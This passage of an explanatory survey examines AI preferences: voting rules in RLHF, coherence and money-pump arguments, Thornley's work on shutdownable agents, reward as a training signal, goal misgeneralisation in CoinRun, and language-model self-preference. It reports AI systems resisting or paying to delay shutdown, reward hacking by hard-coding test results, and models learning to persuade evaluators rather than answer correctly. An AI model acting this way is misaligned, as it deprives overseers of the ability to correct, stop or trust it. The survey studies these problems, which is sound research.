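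| Options | A fixed, finite list | Every possible prompt and answer, of which evaluators see a sample |
| Result | One winner or a few | A score for any answer, including new ones |
| Test | Whether the rule treats these voters and options well | Whether the scores also work for new prompts and answers |

Some conditions for voting rules make little sense when the aim is to score answers nobody has seen. For example, the requirement that a majority's first choice must win doesn't apply directly. Dai and Fleisig rewrite other conditions, including unanimity, to cover unseen answers and people who never voted.

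They also think strategic voting is a less pressing problem when there are so many options. It can still work when there are few. In the novel example, the 55 per cent who want A to win could claim to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average win rate to 45 per cent and put A first. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but people voting on the behaviour of a model they use might.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to combine it. They expect this to produce fairer systems that more people accept. They also expect it to improve accuracy on factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to overlook something important.

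One proposal is to have a jury rank the same set of answers, combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule, and train the reward model on the result. Another is to train a model to predict how different people would rate an answer, then simulate a vote among a representative sample. Both would make the voting rule explicit, so people could criticize it, whereas in ordinary RLHF the loss function determines the rule implicitly.

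The theory can show which conditions conflict, but not which to give up or who should vote. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether every rater should count equally, since some may know much more than others. They also doubt that researchers can safely correct raters' biases, because a correction might remove real information or be used to suppress inconvenient opinions. A voting rule uses only the rankings it receives, so it doesn't resolve Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection that preferences leave out people's reasons. Conitzer and colleagues suggest one way to include reasons, by treating ethical principles as voters that each rank the answers.

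### Whose preference the result is

In the novel example, the fitted ranking is B, A, C, which no rater holds. Gölz and colleagues say such a reward model represents a "mythical user". The ranking could still be the group's preference, since a committee can adopt a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

On the behavioural reading, the raters have a group preference only if their collective choices are consistent. Under the Borda count, they choose A when the options are A and B, but B when C is added, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Majority voting on each pair avoids the reversal in this example, but the three friends' choices would still be inconsistent. Whichever evening they pick from all three, a majority would choose another evening over it if those were the only two options.

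On the mentalist reading, a group has a preference if it has a state that guides what it does. Hausman and Guala allow that a committee can have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on its beliefs. A committee can discuss its options, adopt a ranking, act on it and revise it later. Raters who work separately for a contractor do none of this as a group, and they may never learn what ranking their choices produced.

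When raters disagree, the ranking fitted to their judgments is better described as the result of a decision procedure. Calling it "human preferences" hides the developer's choice of voting rule, though this does little harm when the raters agree. A model trained on the ranking does act on it repeatedly, but any disposition to do so belongs to the model, not to the raters.

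## Whether a capable agent must have consistent preferences

An agent can have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, a highly capable agent won't have such preferences because they would lead it to waste resources. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-improving AI systems would come to act as if they were maximising expected utility, since any other pattern of choice wastes resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made similar arguments, and these are now called *coherence arguments*.

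Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, sets out the reasoning before criticising it. A strategy is *dominated* if some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. According to the argument, an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. If people could spot such a mistake in a system much more capable than themselves, the system could also spot and correct it. So very capable systems should look to us like expected utility maximisers. This conclusion worries people because an agent that consistently pursues almost any goal has some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

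### A pump for a cycle

Suppose an agent prefers a lamp to a clock, a clock to a radio, and a radio to a lamp. It owns the lamp and £100. A trader offers it the radio for the lamp and £1, then the clock for the radio and £1, then the lamp for the clock and £1. The agent likes each swap, and ends up with the lamp and £97. After 33 rounds it has the lamp and £1. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and it needs several assumptions:

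- Each preference is strong enough that the agent will pay £1 to act on it.
- The preferences stay the same as the trades go on, and don't depend on what the agent used to own.
- The trader knows the preferences, and the agent keeps dealing with the trader.
- The agent judges each offer by itself, without looking ahead.

An agent that looks ahead can avoid being exploited in this way. Suppose it knows that there will be three offers and that the trader leaves after any refusal. It can work out that it would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would mean ending up with the lamp. It prefers the radio to the lamp, so it refuses the second offer, having paid £1 for one swap that it wanted.

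Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets a stricter standard, on which the agent must lose even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. A different sequence meets this standard. The agent again owns the lamp, and the trader makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay £1 to keep the lamp.
2. Swap the lamp for the clock, free of charge.
3. Swap the lamp for the radio, free of charge.

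If the agent reached the last offer, it would take the radio. So at the second offer it is choosing between the clock and the radio, and it would take the clock. At the first offer it is choosing between the lamp with £1 less and the clock, so it pays the £1. It could have kept the lamp without paying by refusing every offer.

This money pump works on an agent that chooses each step based on what it expects to do later. An agent that could stick to a plan would decide in advance to refuse all three offers and would lose nothing. But to follow that plan, it would have to keep the lamp at the last step even though it prefers the radio.

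Even a sound money pump shows only that an agent could lose money to a suitable trader. The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and so will act as if maximising expected utility. He concludes that it fails, but thinks the way it fails is useful for modelling such systems. One weak point is the assumption that an agent that avoids likely losses will also avoid every possible loss. An agent with preferences over 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs to keep consistent, and removing a cycle that no trader will ever find may not be worth the effort. Training that rewards good results would tend to remove the inconsistencies that spoil those results and leave the others alone.

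### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah raises a deeper objection, accepting that capable agents will maximise expected utility but denying that we learn anything from this. A bicycle light that flashes once a second, for example, always maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the light has flashed once a second from the start, and 0 to every other history. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, the same construction works for any behaviour, since some utility function rates the agent's actual history above all others. Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the woman does outside the doughnut shop, works in much the same way.

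The trick also works for the victim of the pump. If we assign utility 1 to the history in which the agent trades in a circle from lamp to radio to clock until its money runs out, the trader has given the agent exactly what it wanted. The result is a loss only if we assume that the agent cares about nothing but which object and how much money it ends up with. The pump therefore depends on restricting the options, just as the coffee drinker's choices were inconsistent only when the options were "coffee" and "tea".

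One response to Shah's argument is to limit which utility functions count. The *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The usual candidate for that connection is simplicity. The goal "checkmate the opponent", together with a search for moves that achieve it, predicts a good chess program's play in positions nobody has seen before, whereas the bicycle light's utility function just restates the flashing pattern. On this view, the agents to worry about are those whose behaviour follows from a simple utility function over outcomes.

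Assuming that the agent has simple goals makes the conclusion informative, but money pumps don't support that assumption. An agent with a thousand unrelated wishes is as safe from exploitation through trades as an agent with one, provided that it trades its wishes off consistently. Evidence for simple goals has to come from elsewhere, such as the way developers train systems to complete tasks.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim. An agent that already cares about some outcomes has a reason to remove any inconsistency that keeps it from achieving them. This creates a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which Grace takes to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The pressure need not be strong enough to make the agent fully goal-directed.

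Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, thinks better evidence that AI systems will become coherent would not help much until someone explains what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser. He has described the difficulty as a dilemma. If preferences can be over whole histories, every agent is coherent. If they can only be over states of the world, coherence is a real constraint, but a capable agent need not care only about states. People, for example, often care how they won a game as well as whether they won it. The simplicity reply offers a way to avoid both problems by allowing preferences over histories as long as a short description covers them, but there is no generally accepted standard for how short the description must be.

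### Preferences with gaps

Expected utility theory also requires completeness, and a coherence argument must show that an agent with gaps in its ranking will lose something. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as proof that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that these theorems don't prove this, and that no theorem shows that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes completeness and doesn't cover agents that lack it.

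Some readers thought this was a dispute about wording, since a theorem with debatable premises can still be about coherence. They also found completeness a reasonable premise and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system whose preferences are incomplete.

Suppose an agent is booking a holiday. It prefers a seaside cottage with breakfast (A+) to the same cottage without breakfast (A), and it can't rank either against a mountain hut (B). This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, since an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer A+ to B. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves an agent with a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. We can picture the set here as a range of weights on swimming and walking. A+ ranks above A under every weight in the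 range, but the hut ranks first under some weights and last under others.

In the money pump for this agent, the agent starts with the cottage and breakfast. A trader offers to swap them for the hut. The agent has no preference between the two options, so it may well accept. The trader then offers the cottage without breakfast in exchange for the hut, and the agent may accept again, losing its breakfast and gaining nothing. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, it was never required to make either swap.

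An agent can avoid this loss by swapping only for something strictly better. But suppose it starts with the plain cottage, and the trader first offers the hut, then offers to exchange the hut for the cottage with breakfast. If the agent refuses the hut, it never gets the second offer, and it keeps the plain cottage when it could have had the one with breakfast.

Thornley proposes another policy, which is never to take an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. In the original pump, an agent that gave up the cottage with breakfast for the hut would then refuse the plain cottage. To handle the case that starts with the plain cottage, the agent must also look ahead. It can list the results of all the plans open to it, rule out any that is worse than another, and keep to the plans that remain:

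| Starts with | Possible results | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Cottage with breakfast | A+, B, A | A |
| Plain cottage | A, B, A+ | A |

The agent never ends up with A in either case and never has to act against a preference. An agent with circular preferences, by contrast, had to refuse a radio it wanted to escape the second pump. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, states several theorems to show that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow dominated strategies.

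Gustafsson reaches a different verdict because he holds that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. When the agent holds the hut and can swap it for the plain cottage, the breakfast it turned down earlier is no longer available, so it should not affect the choice. The principle has some appeal as an account of rationality but is less persuasive as a prediction about machines, because a program can store a list of the options it has refused. A program that consults this list will less often end up with something worse than an option it refused.

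Wentworth and Lorell object on other grounds. Wentworth had once described an agent that won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy, and had seen nothing wrong with it. In *Why Not Subagents?* he says he now thinks incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. The two argue that such an agent would do better, even by its original preferences, if it committed to a more complete ranking. Suppose our agent has the cottage half the time, with a chance to swap it for a hut with breakfast, and the hut the other half, with a chance to swap it for a cottage with breakfast. Whether it always refuses or always accepts, it gets cottages and huts equally often, but it gets breakfast only if it accepts.

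Always refusing is clearly a mistake here, but as Thornley replied, the mistake comes from the rule of rejecting any swap that isn't a strict improvement. An agent that compared whole policies would drop "always refuse" and be left with three others: accept every swap, accept only when it has the cottage, and accept only when it has the hut. It would prefer none of these to another, so it would avoid the dominated strategy and still have the gap in its preferences.

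Another worry is that the gap may close in practice. Once the agent has given up the cottage with breakfast for the hut, it refuses the plain cottage, just as if it had always preferred the hut. Critics call this *trammelling*. One commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* complains that planning everything in advance merely does all the trammelling at the start. The complaint has some merit, because an observer could often fit a complete ranking to what the agent does within a single series of trades. The agent might choose differently in a new series, so no single ranking need fit every series. But if an agent treats its whole existence as one long series, it may never behave differently from an agent with a complete ranking, and anyone relying on the gap for safety would lose that protection.

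### Lacking a preference as choosing at random

Thornley is interested in gaps because of the *shutdown problem*, which is how to design useful agents that don't resist being switched off. He proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if its off switch isn't pressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the switch itself. An agent with a gap between the two outcomes has no motive to do either.

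Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train agents that have preferences between many pairs of *trajectories* of the same length (the time until shutdown), but none between trajectories of different lengths. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

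Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In the main example, a run ended after four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An ordinary reward would teach the agent always to press the button. Thornley and colleagues instead had each agent repeat the same grid 64 times and multiplied its reward by

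λ^(N − (i − 1)/k),

where λ was 0.9, i is the number of the current run, N is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose the first two runs were both long. In the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11, for a short one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't tell one run from the next. They prove that its best remaining policy is to pick each length with equal probability and then collect the most valuable coins it can in the time.

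The measure of *neutrality* was the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths and 0 when it always chooses the same one. The measure of *usefulness* was the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose. Ten agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Ten trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 and 0.94.

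*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. On grids not used in training, the networks trained for neutrality were 11 or 18 per cent more useful than ordinary ones, depending on the learning algorithm. A fuller account of the project, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, suggests that random choice may have kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely. It also reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, Qwen chose long runs with probability 0.995 and Llama with probability 0.79. After training, both probabilities were within 0.02 of 0.5.

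Thornley and colleagues respond to the objection that an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown would choose at random whether to resist, and so be useless. They argue that real agents never directly choose how long they run. Every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, and resisting means giving something up. They compare the agent to a customer whose free ice cream flavour is decided by spinning a wheel. If she has no preference between the flavours, she won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. They expect competent agents to reason the same way, though they call the argument somewhat speculative.

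The language models offered a way to test it. Researchers gave them choices of roughly this form (the numbers here are only an illustration):

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 80% chance, score 10 | 20% chance, score 50 | 18 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 20% chance, score 9 | 80% chance, score 45 | 37.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will give up some score at each length for a better chance of late shutdown. An agent with no preference between lengths should refuse, because comparing early shutdown with early and late with late shows that the trade is worse in both cases. Training made both models less likely to accept the trade, although the training examples included no such gambles. Qwen's average probability of accepting fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. When delaying shutdown also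 raised the score at each length, Qwen favoured the delay, as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant even then, so it may have learned a cruder rule, such as not interfering with shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neutral agents, which choose at random between short and long runs, perform much worse than ordinary agents. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that chooses each with equal probability averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Both score 1 on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which ignores the coins lost by choosing the short run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure departs from the everyday meaning of "usefulness". Thornley has argued that neutral agents can still be useful in the everyday sense when they choose between gambles, but the project has yet to test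 this.

Thorstad also doubts that the gap is necessary. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. That would be a simpler solution if developers could rely on it. Thornley and colleagues want protection in case training goes wrong and the system doesn't care what people ask. They hope that indifference to how long it runs will be easier to instil than good values.

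This definition of preference is useful for research because anyone can test for a preference by repeating a choice, and an algorithm can reward the pattern of choices. The definition also distinguishes gaps in preference from indifference. Suppose an agent always takes a long run with two coins over a long run with one, but chooses at random between either of these and a short run with one coin. If it were indifferent between the long and short runs with one coin, it would always take the long run with two coins over the short run. Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of their first grids, so no single agent showed the whole pattern, and they infer it from the choices of several.

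The definition fits less well with other uses of the word "preference". Thornley and colleagues count even a fairly biased choice as lacking a preference. In a test where one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5. An agent scores 0.5 if it chooses one length 89 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rate implies a utility gap of about 2, a clear preference.

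Random choice can also have many causes. An agent may be unable to tell the options apart, it may be exploring, or it may value being unpredictable, as the owner of the patrolling robot does. This last motive is worryingly close to what the training rewards, since an agent gains by mixing short and long runs. Conversely, a person who can't rank two careers may still pick the same one every time, out of habit or because it was listed first, and under the definition she would wrongly count as preferring it.

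Whether a language model counts as having a preference can even depend on a setting. Developers can have a model sample its answers in proportion to their probabilities or always give the most probable one. A model that puts 51 per cent on a long run lacks a preference if it samples its answers, but has one if it always gives the most probable answer. The researchers avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly, but their results then fall short of the theory, under which a neutral agent should *always* refuse to pay for a later shutdown. Qwen still gave paying a probability of 0.30, so by the project's own definition it had no preference between paying and leaving the timing alone.

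## What it takes for a trained system to have preferences of its own

Thornley and colleagues rewarded their agents for mixing short and long runs, and the agents learned to do so. The reward reflected the researchers' preference, and the agents may or may not have formed preferences of their own. If they did, they might prefer the reward, the coins, or something that merely accompanied the coins during training.

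### Reward as a signal and reward as an aim

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it is usually a mistake to think a reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, even though textbooks describe it as trying to maximise reward. The training program uses the reward to adjust the network, and each adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action. Those computations are seldom about reward. In Turner's example, a person enjoys a pizza with friends, and the pleasure strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the pizza shop is close and the friends are good company. The person therefore comes to want pizza and company. Similarly, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin would get better at spotting rubbish and carrying it there. If it later discovered a button that delivers reward directly, it would have no particular reason to press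 it, because its training never strengthened an interest in the button.

Training keeps the policies that earn the most reward, but Turner argues that this favours anything that goes along with reward as strongly as it favours aiming at reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in every training room, training also favours heading for red objects. Evolution similarly favoured creatures that spread their genes, but people mostly want other things.

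Turner mainly had in mind agents that don't plan with an explicit model of the world. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that do. It describes such an agent as having desires about things in its model of the world, plus a separate process that edits those desires whenever an outcome is more or less rewarding than expected. The process may attribute the difference to whatever the agent was thinking about at the time, which could sometimes be the reward itself. According to the essay, the agent is therefore more likely to develop a weak drive for reward that competes with its other desires than a strong one that replaces them all. Someone who has loved sweets since childhood doesn't start craving a particular brain signal after learning that sweets cause it, because they already expect the reward from sweets and so it doesn't trigger an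 edit. De Font-Reaulx adds that desires can change without any new reward. For example, a person who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

There is a reasonable case for the opposing view. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, including those that estimate the future reward each state leads to and choose the action with the highest estimate. With enough exploration, such an algorithm would find a button that delivers reward and learn to press it. Turner answers that real agents don't try everything, so they may never learn to press it, just as people who never take an addictive drug don't become addicted to it.

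Another argument is that training on many tasks could lead an agent to pursue reward. Solving mazes and writing sonnets have little in common except that both earn reward, so thoughts about reward could be strengthened more often than thoughts about either task. Turner accepts this as a possibility. He has also withdrawn one of his original arguments, that an agent early in training has no concept of reward and so cannot start to pursue it. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. That text probably also describes clever machines pursuing reward, and the model may imitate them.

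Under Turner's behavioural test, a system is a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Much of what researchers call "reward hacking" doesn't meet this standard. When a coding model writes the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem, it earns a high reward, but a model that aimed only to pass the tests would do the same. Turner thinks nearly all the cases observed up to 2025 were of this kind. He cites an Anthropic experiment that led a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, which the model almost never did. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it is a reward optimiser either. "To get a higher reward, I should do this" could state its real aim, but it could also be a loose way of talking about doing well, or a phrase picked up from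 text about AI.

### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known demonstration that an agent can learn a different aim from the one its designers rewarded is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and lava. The agent earned reward only by collecting a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

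They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the lava would show only a failure of ability. In a second game, a mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The agent in the first game missed the coin less often when Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues placed it at random more often during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level.

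The original agent may not have preferred the end of the level to the coin, since a habit of moving right would produce much the same results as a desire to reach the end. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that picked at random from three ways of moving right. The random program got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time and the trained agent about 59 per cent, a difference that could come entirely from dodging monsters and lava. On one level, the trained agent jumped up and down indefinitely while the coin lay to its left.

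*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the underlying problem formally. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two objectives, U and Ũ, if exactly the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. If the coin is always at the end, "get the coin" and "reach the end" are two such objectives. The paper shows that an agent trained in an ambiguous environment may optimise the unintended objective in new situations. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring what a person wants, where several reward functions fitted the person's behaviour.

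The same paper applies the definition to a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label in its training data is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only when the engineer would be wrong, and the training data contains no such case.

A model can acquire an aim its developers didn't intend through ambiguity in its training, or because the feedback itself rewards the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the second problem *misspecification* and distinguishes it from misgeneralisation, for which it still uses CoinRun as its example. In one experiment it describes, the feedback in effect rewarded language models for convincing evaluators that their answers were correct. The models got better at this, but no better at answering correctly.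 Their answers alone don't show whether they had acquired an aim of winning approval or just a set of persuasive habits.

Researchers have also continued to study games, where the possible aims are easier to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared ways of choosing training levels in three games. Policies that misgeneralised still scored well on the unintended goal, which the researchers had never used in training.

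### Four claims about what a model prefers

Researchers who write that a model "prefers" something may be making any of several claims. The table ranks four of them by strength. The ranking is our own.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| *Skew:* the model's outputs favour one option | A count of outputs, compared with what chance or a neutral system would give |
| *Disposition:* the model would choose the option in a wide range of settings | Repeated choices with the wording, order and context changed, including choices it has to carry out |
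| *Evaluation:* the choice depends on an evaluative representation, an internal state that encodes how good an option is to the system | A measurement of that state, and a change in the choice when researchers alter the state |
| *Welfare:* getting the option is good for the model | A state of the right kind, and a theory of welfare on which satisfying it counts |

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names beside each. On its public website, GPT-4o's pairings favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" 98 per cent of the time. Through OpenAI's programming interface, the figure was 53 per cent, close to chance. The difference is probably due to a hidden instruction on the website identifying the model as ChatGPT. Adding that instruction through the interface raised the figure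 to 94 per cent, while telling the model that it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2 per cent.

Whether a model's preference for its own name looks consistent depends on how one describes the options. A preference for "the name I have been given" over "some other name" is a much better candidate for a stable disposition than a preference for "GPT" over "Gemini", which reverses when one sentence gives the model the other name. The effect appeared even when the rival was Kingo, a model the researchers had invented. But a preference that survives changes of name might still exist only in word-association tasks. Lehr and colleagues report similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technology, which is better evidence of a disposition than more word lists would be. Later experiments, in which models choose between tasks, were designed to measure dispositions directly.

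A system's disposition to act in a certain way doesn't show that it evaluates its options. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* gives the example of a cockroach, which has hair cells on its head that respond to a gust of air and reliably set it running. Nothing inside the cockroach has to compare running with staying. Spurrett reserves the word "preference" for states that rank the available actions given what the organism detects. Such states are useful when actions have many different benefits and drawbacks, because an animal that is both thirsty and in danger needs some common measure to compare water with safety.

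On this view, an evaluation can be quite simple. Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs, and points to reinforcement-learning programs that learn which action is best in each state without any model of what the action leads to. He adds that these programs often get help that an animal wouldn't. For example, a program that learns chess usually receives the position of every piece, so it doesn't have to recognise a bishop.

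Chess also shows why having welfare doesn't follow from evaluating outcomes. A typical chess program scores the positions it could reach and plays towards the best. These scores are a clear case of evaluative representation, since changing them changes the program's moves, but hardly anyone thinks that losing a game is bad for the program.

The stronger claims don't always include the weaker ones. A person may judge every morning that exercise would be best and never exercise, which is an evaluation without the matching disposition. Some theories of welfare require only a disposition, so a philosopher could accept the last claim in the table while rejecting the one before it.

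### Theories of desire and the party planner

Philosophers have mostly discussed whether machines have *desires*. An agent's preferences rank its desires when it can't satisfy them all. The main theories disagree about what a desire is, and an agent from Smallville, a simulated town, is a good test of them.

Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town, in 2023. Each inhabitant is a *language agent*, a program that combines a language model with files and routines for memory and planning. The agent records its observations in a text file, uses the language model to identify which memories matter, and plans its day based on the results. One inhabitant's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

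According to *dispositionalism*, to desire something is to have a suitable set of tendencies. In Robert Stalnaker's version, the agent must tend to act in ways that would bring the thing about if its beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that the party planner meets this condition, because its invitations would lead to a party if its beliefs about the town were correct. Some dispositionalists also require tendencies to have conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel defends such a view of belief, on which a system with all the other tendencies but no experiences would be a borderline case of believing.

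According to *interpretationism*, whether a system has preferences depends on what best explains its behaviour as a whole. For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its behaviour well. An observer who did not attribute the goal of holding a party to the planner would see its conversations as unrelated.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the rival idea that language models are more like photocopiers, which pass on meanings that people have already created. They defend much of this idea but find a problem when a model uses a new name for a new thing. Suppose the planner makes up a party game and names it. No earlier human text could have given that name its meaning. If the system had beliefs, desires and intentions, it could have meant the name to refer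 to the game. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an interpretationist can accept this explanation without claiming that the model is conscious or even intelligent.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more doubtful that behaviour supports such explanations. Coding agents provide some of the best evidence, since they break a job into parts, write and test the code, and try something else when a plan fails. But a user sets their goals, and many start each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in wording can also make a language model behave very differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious problem. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single desire, such as pleasing the user,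 may explain all the variation.

Anyone who replies that each conversation creates its own agent can no longer claim that the model has one set of preferences. Someone who replies that the model wants to please the user can keep that claim, but this explanation may fit any behaviour, as the bicycle light's utility function did. It can be tested only if someone can say in advance what a model would do to please a user and what it would do if it wanted something else.

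*Representationalism* requires an internal state that stands for the desired thing and helps to cause the behaviour. The party planner seems to meet this requirement easily. Its desire is a sentence in a text file, and if someone replaced "party" with "concert", the agent would presumably organise a concert. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that its language of thought is English. However, the sentence doesn't record how much the planner wants a party compared with, say, a quiet evening. If the two conflict, the language model has to rank them each time it plans, and it may not rank them the same way each time.

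An ordinary chatbot has no such file, so researchers have to look inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists have the advantage here, because researchers can inspect a network far more thoroughly than a brain. They cite good evidence that language models represent facts. One small model had seen only lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers could work out what was on each square from its internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But they can't tell from a representation of the board which positions the model favours. Experiments on evaluative representations are more recent.

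### Reward, feeling and consistency

Some philosophers connect desire to the way people and animals learn from reward. In *Desire in AI*, Butlin considers this connection as one reason to attribute desires to AI systems, since many of them are trained by reinforcement learning. An earlier paper by Butlin, *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents but *supervised learning*, in which a network learns to match given answers, does not. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to inputs, but only reinforcement learning produces sensitivity to *instrumental value*, meaning how useful an output is for what comes later. For example, a chess program trained by reinforcement learning can give up a queen to win the game, whereas a program trained by supervised learning to label photographs does not learn to give a worse label now in order to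 get an easier photograph next.

If desires come from reward learning, as Butlin's condition requires, it is doubtful that the party planner in Smallville wants a party. The researchers wrote that goal into its description and never trained it with rewards for successful parties. The underlying language model had gone through post-training, but raters rewarded it for good answers, so any desire in Smallville would belong to the language model and concern its answers. Butlin has also questioned whether language agents are agents at all, since they choose what to do by querying a language model.

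*Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), also by Butlin, argues that basic drives such as hunger affect animals' behaviour but are not desires, because experiments show that drives and desires influence action in different ways. A similar distinction could matter for AI systems, since training may give them a fixed tendency that affects their choices without being about any particular outcome.

Other theories connect desire with feeling. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes desires that involve feeling from mere goal states, and thinks that pleasure and displeasure affect nearly all human decisions. The party planner clearly has something like a goal state, but on either view it has no desires that involve feeling unless it can have experiences.

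Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a person could act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it. They also think that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that the aliens had desires before we knew whether they were conscious. These examples suggest that goals can exist without feelings, but they are less effective against Carruthers, who accepts that goal states exist and denies only that they are the same as desires that involve feeling.

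A further requirement is that an agent's goals fit together to some degree. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) contrasts two ways of attributing goals to AI systems. If having a goal just means behaving in a certain pattern, some consistency is part of the definition, because chaotic behaviour wouldn't form the pattern. If goals are instead real internal states, nothing guarantees that they fit together. A network could contain one state that drives it towards a goal and another that drives it away.

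Shea gives the example of holding back at a buffet because his friends would think less of him if he gorged himself. To act sensibly, he has to weigh food against status in roughly the same way over time. An agent that favoured food at one moment and status at the next would keep undoing its own work. Shea concludes that agents need mechanisms to keep these trade-offs stable, and need them more as their ways of pursuing goals become more sophisticated.

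On Shea's account, engineers have to design consistency or train it in, whereas the coherence arguments in the previous section treated it as something that capability would bring. Consistency is also a matter of degree, since people are often inconsistent and still count as agents. The party planner is somewhat consistent within a day because it follows a written plan, but whether it would weigh the party against other goals in the same way next week depends on what the language model happens to produce.

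### Thermostats, roles and imitation

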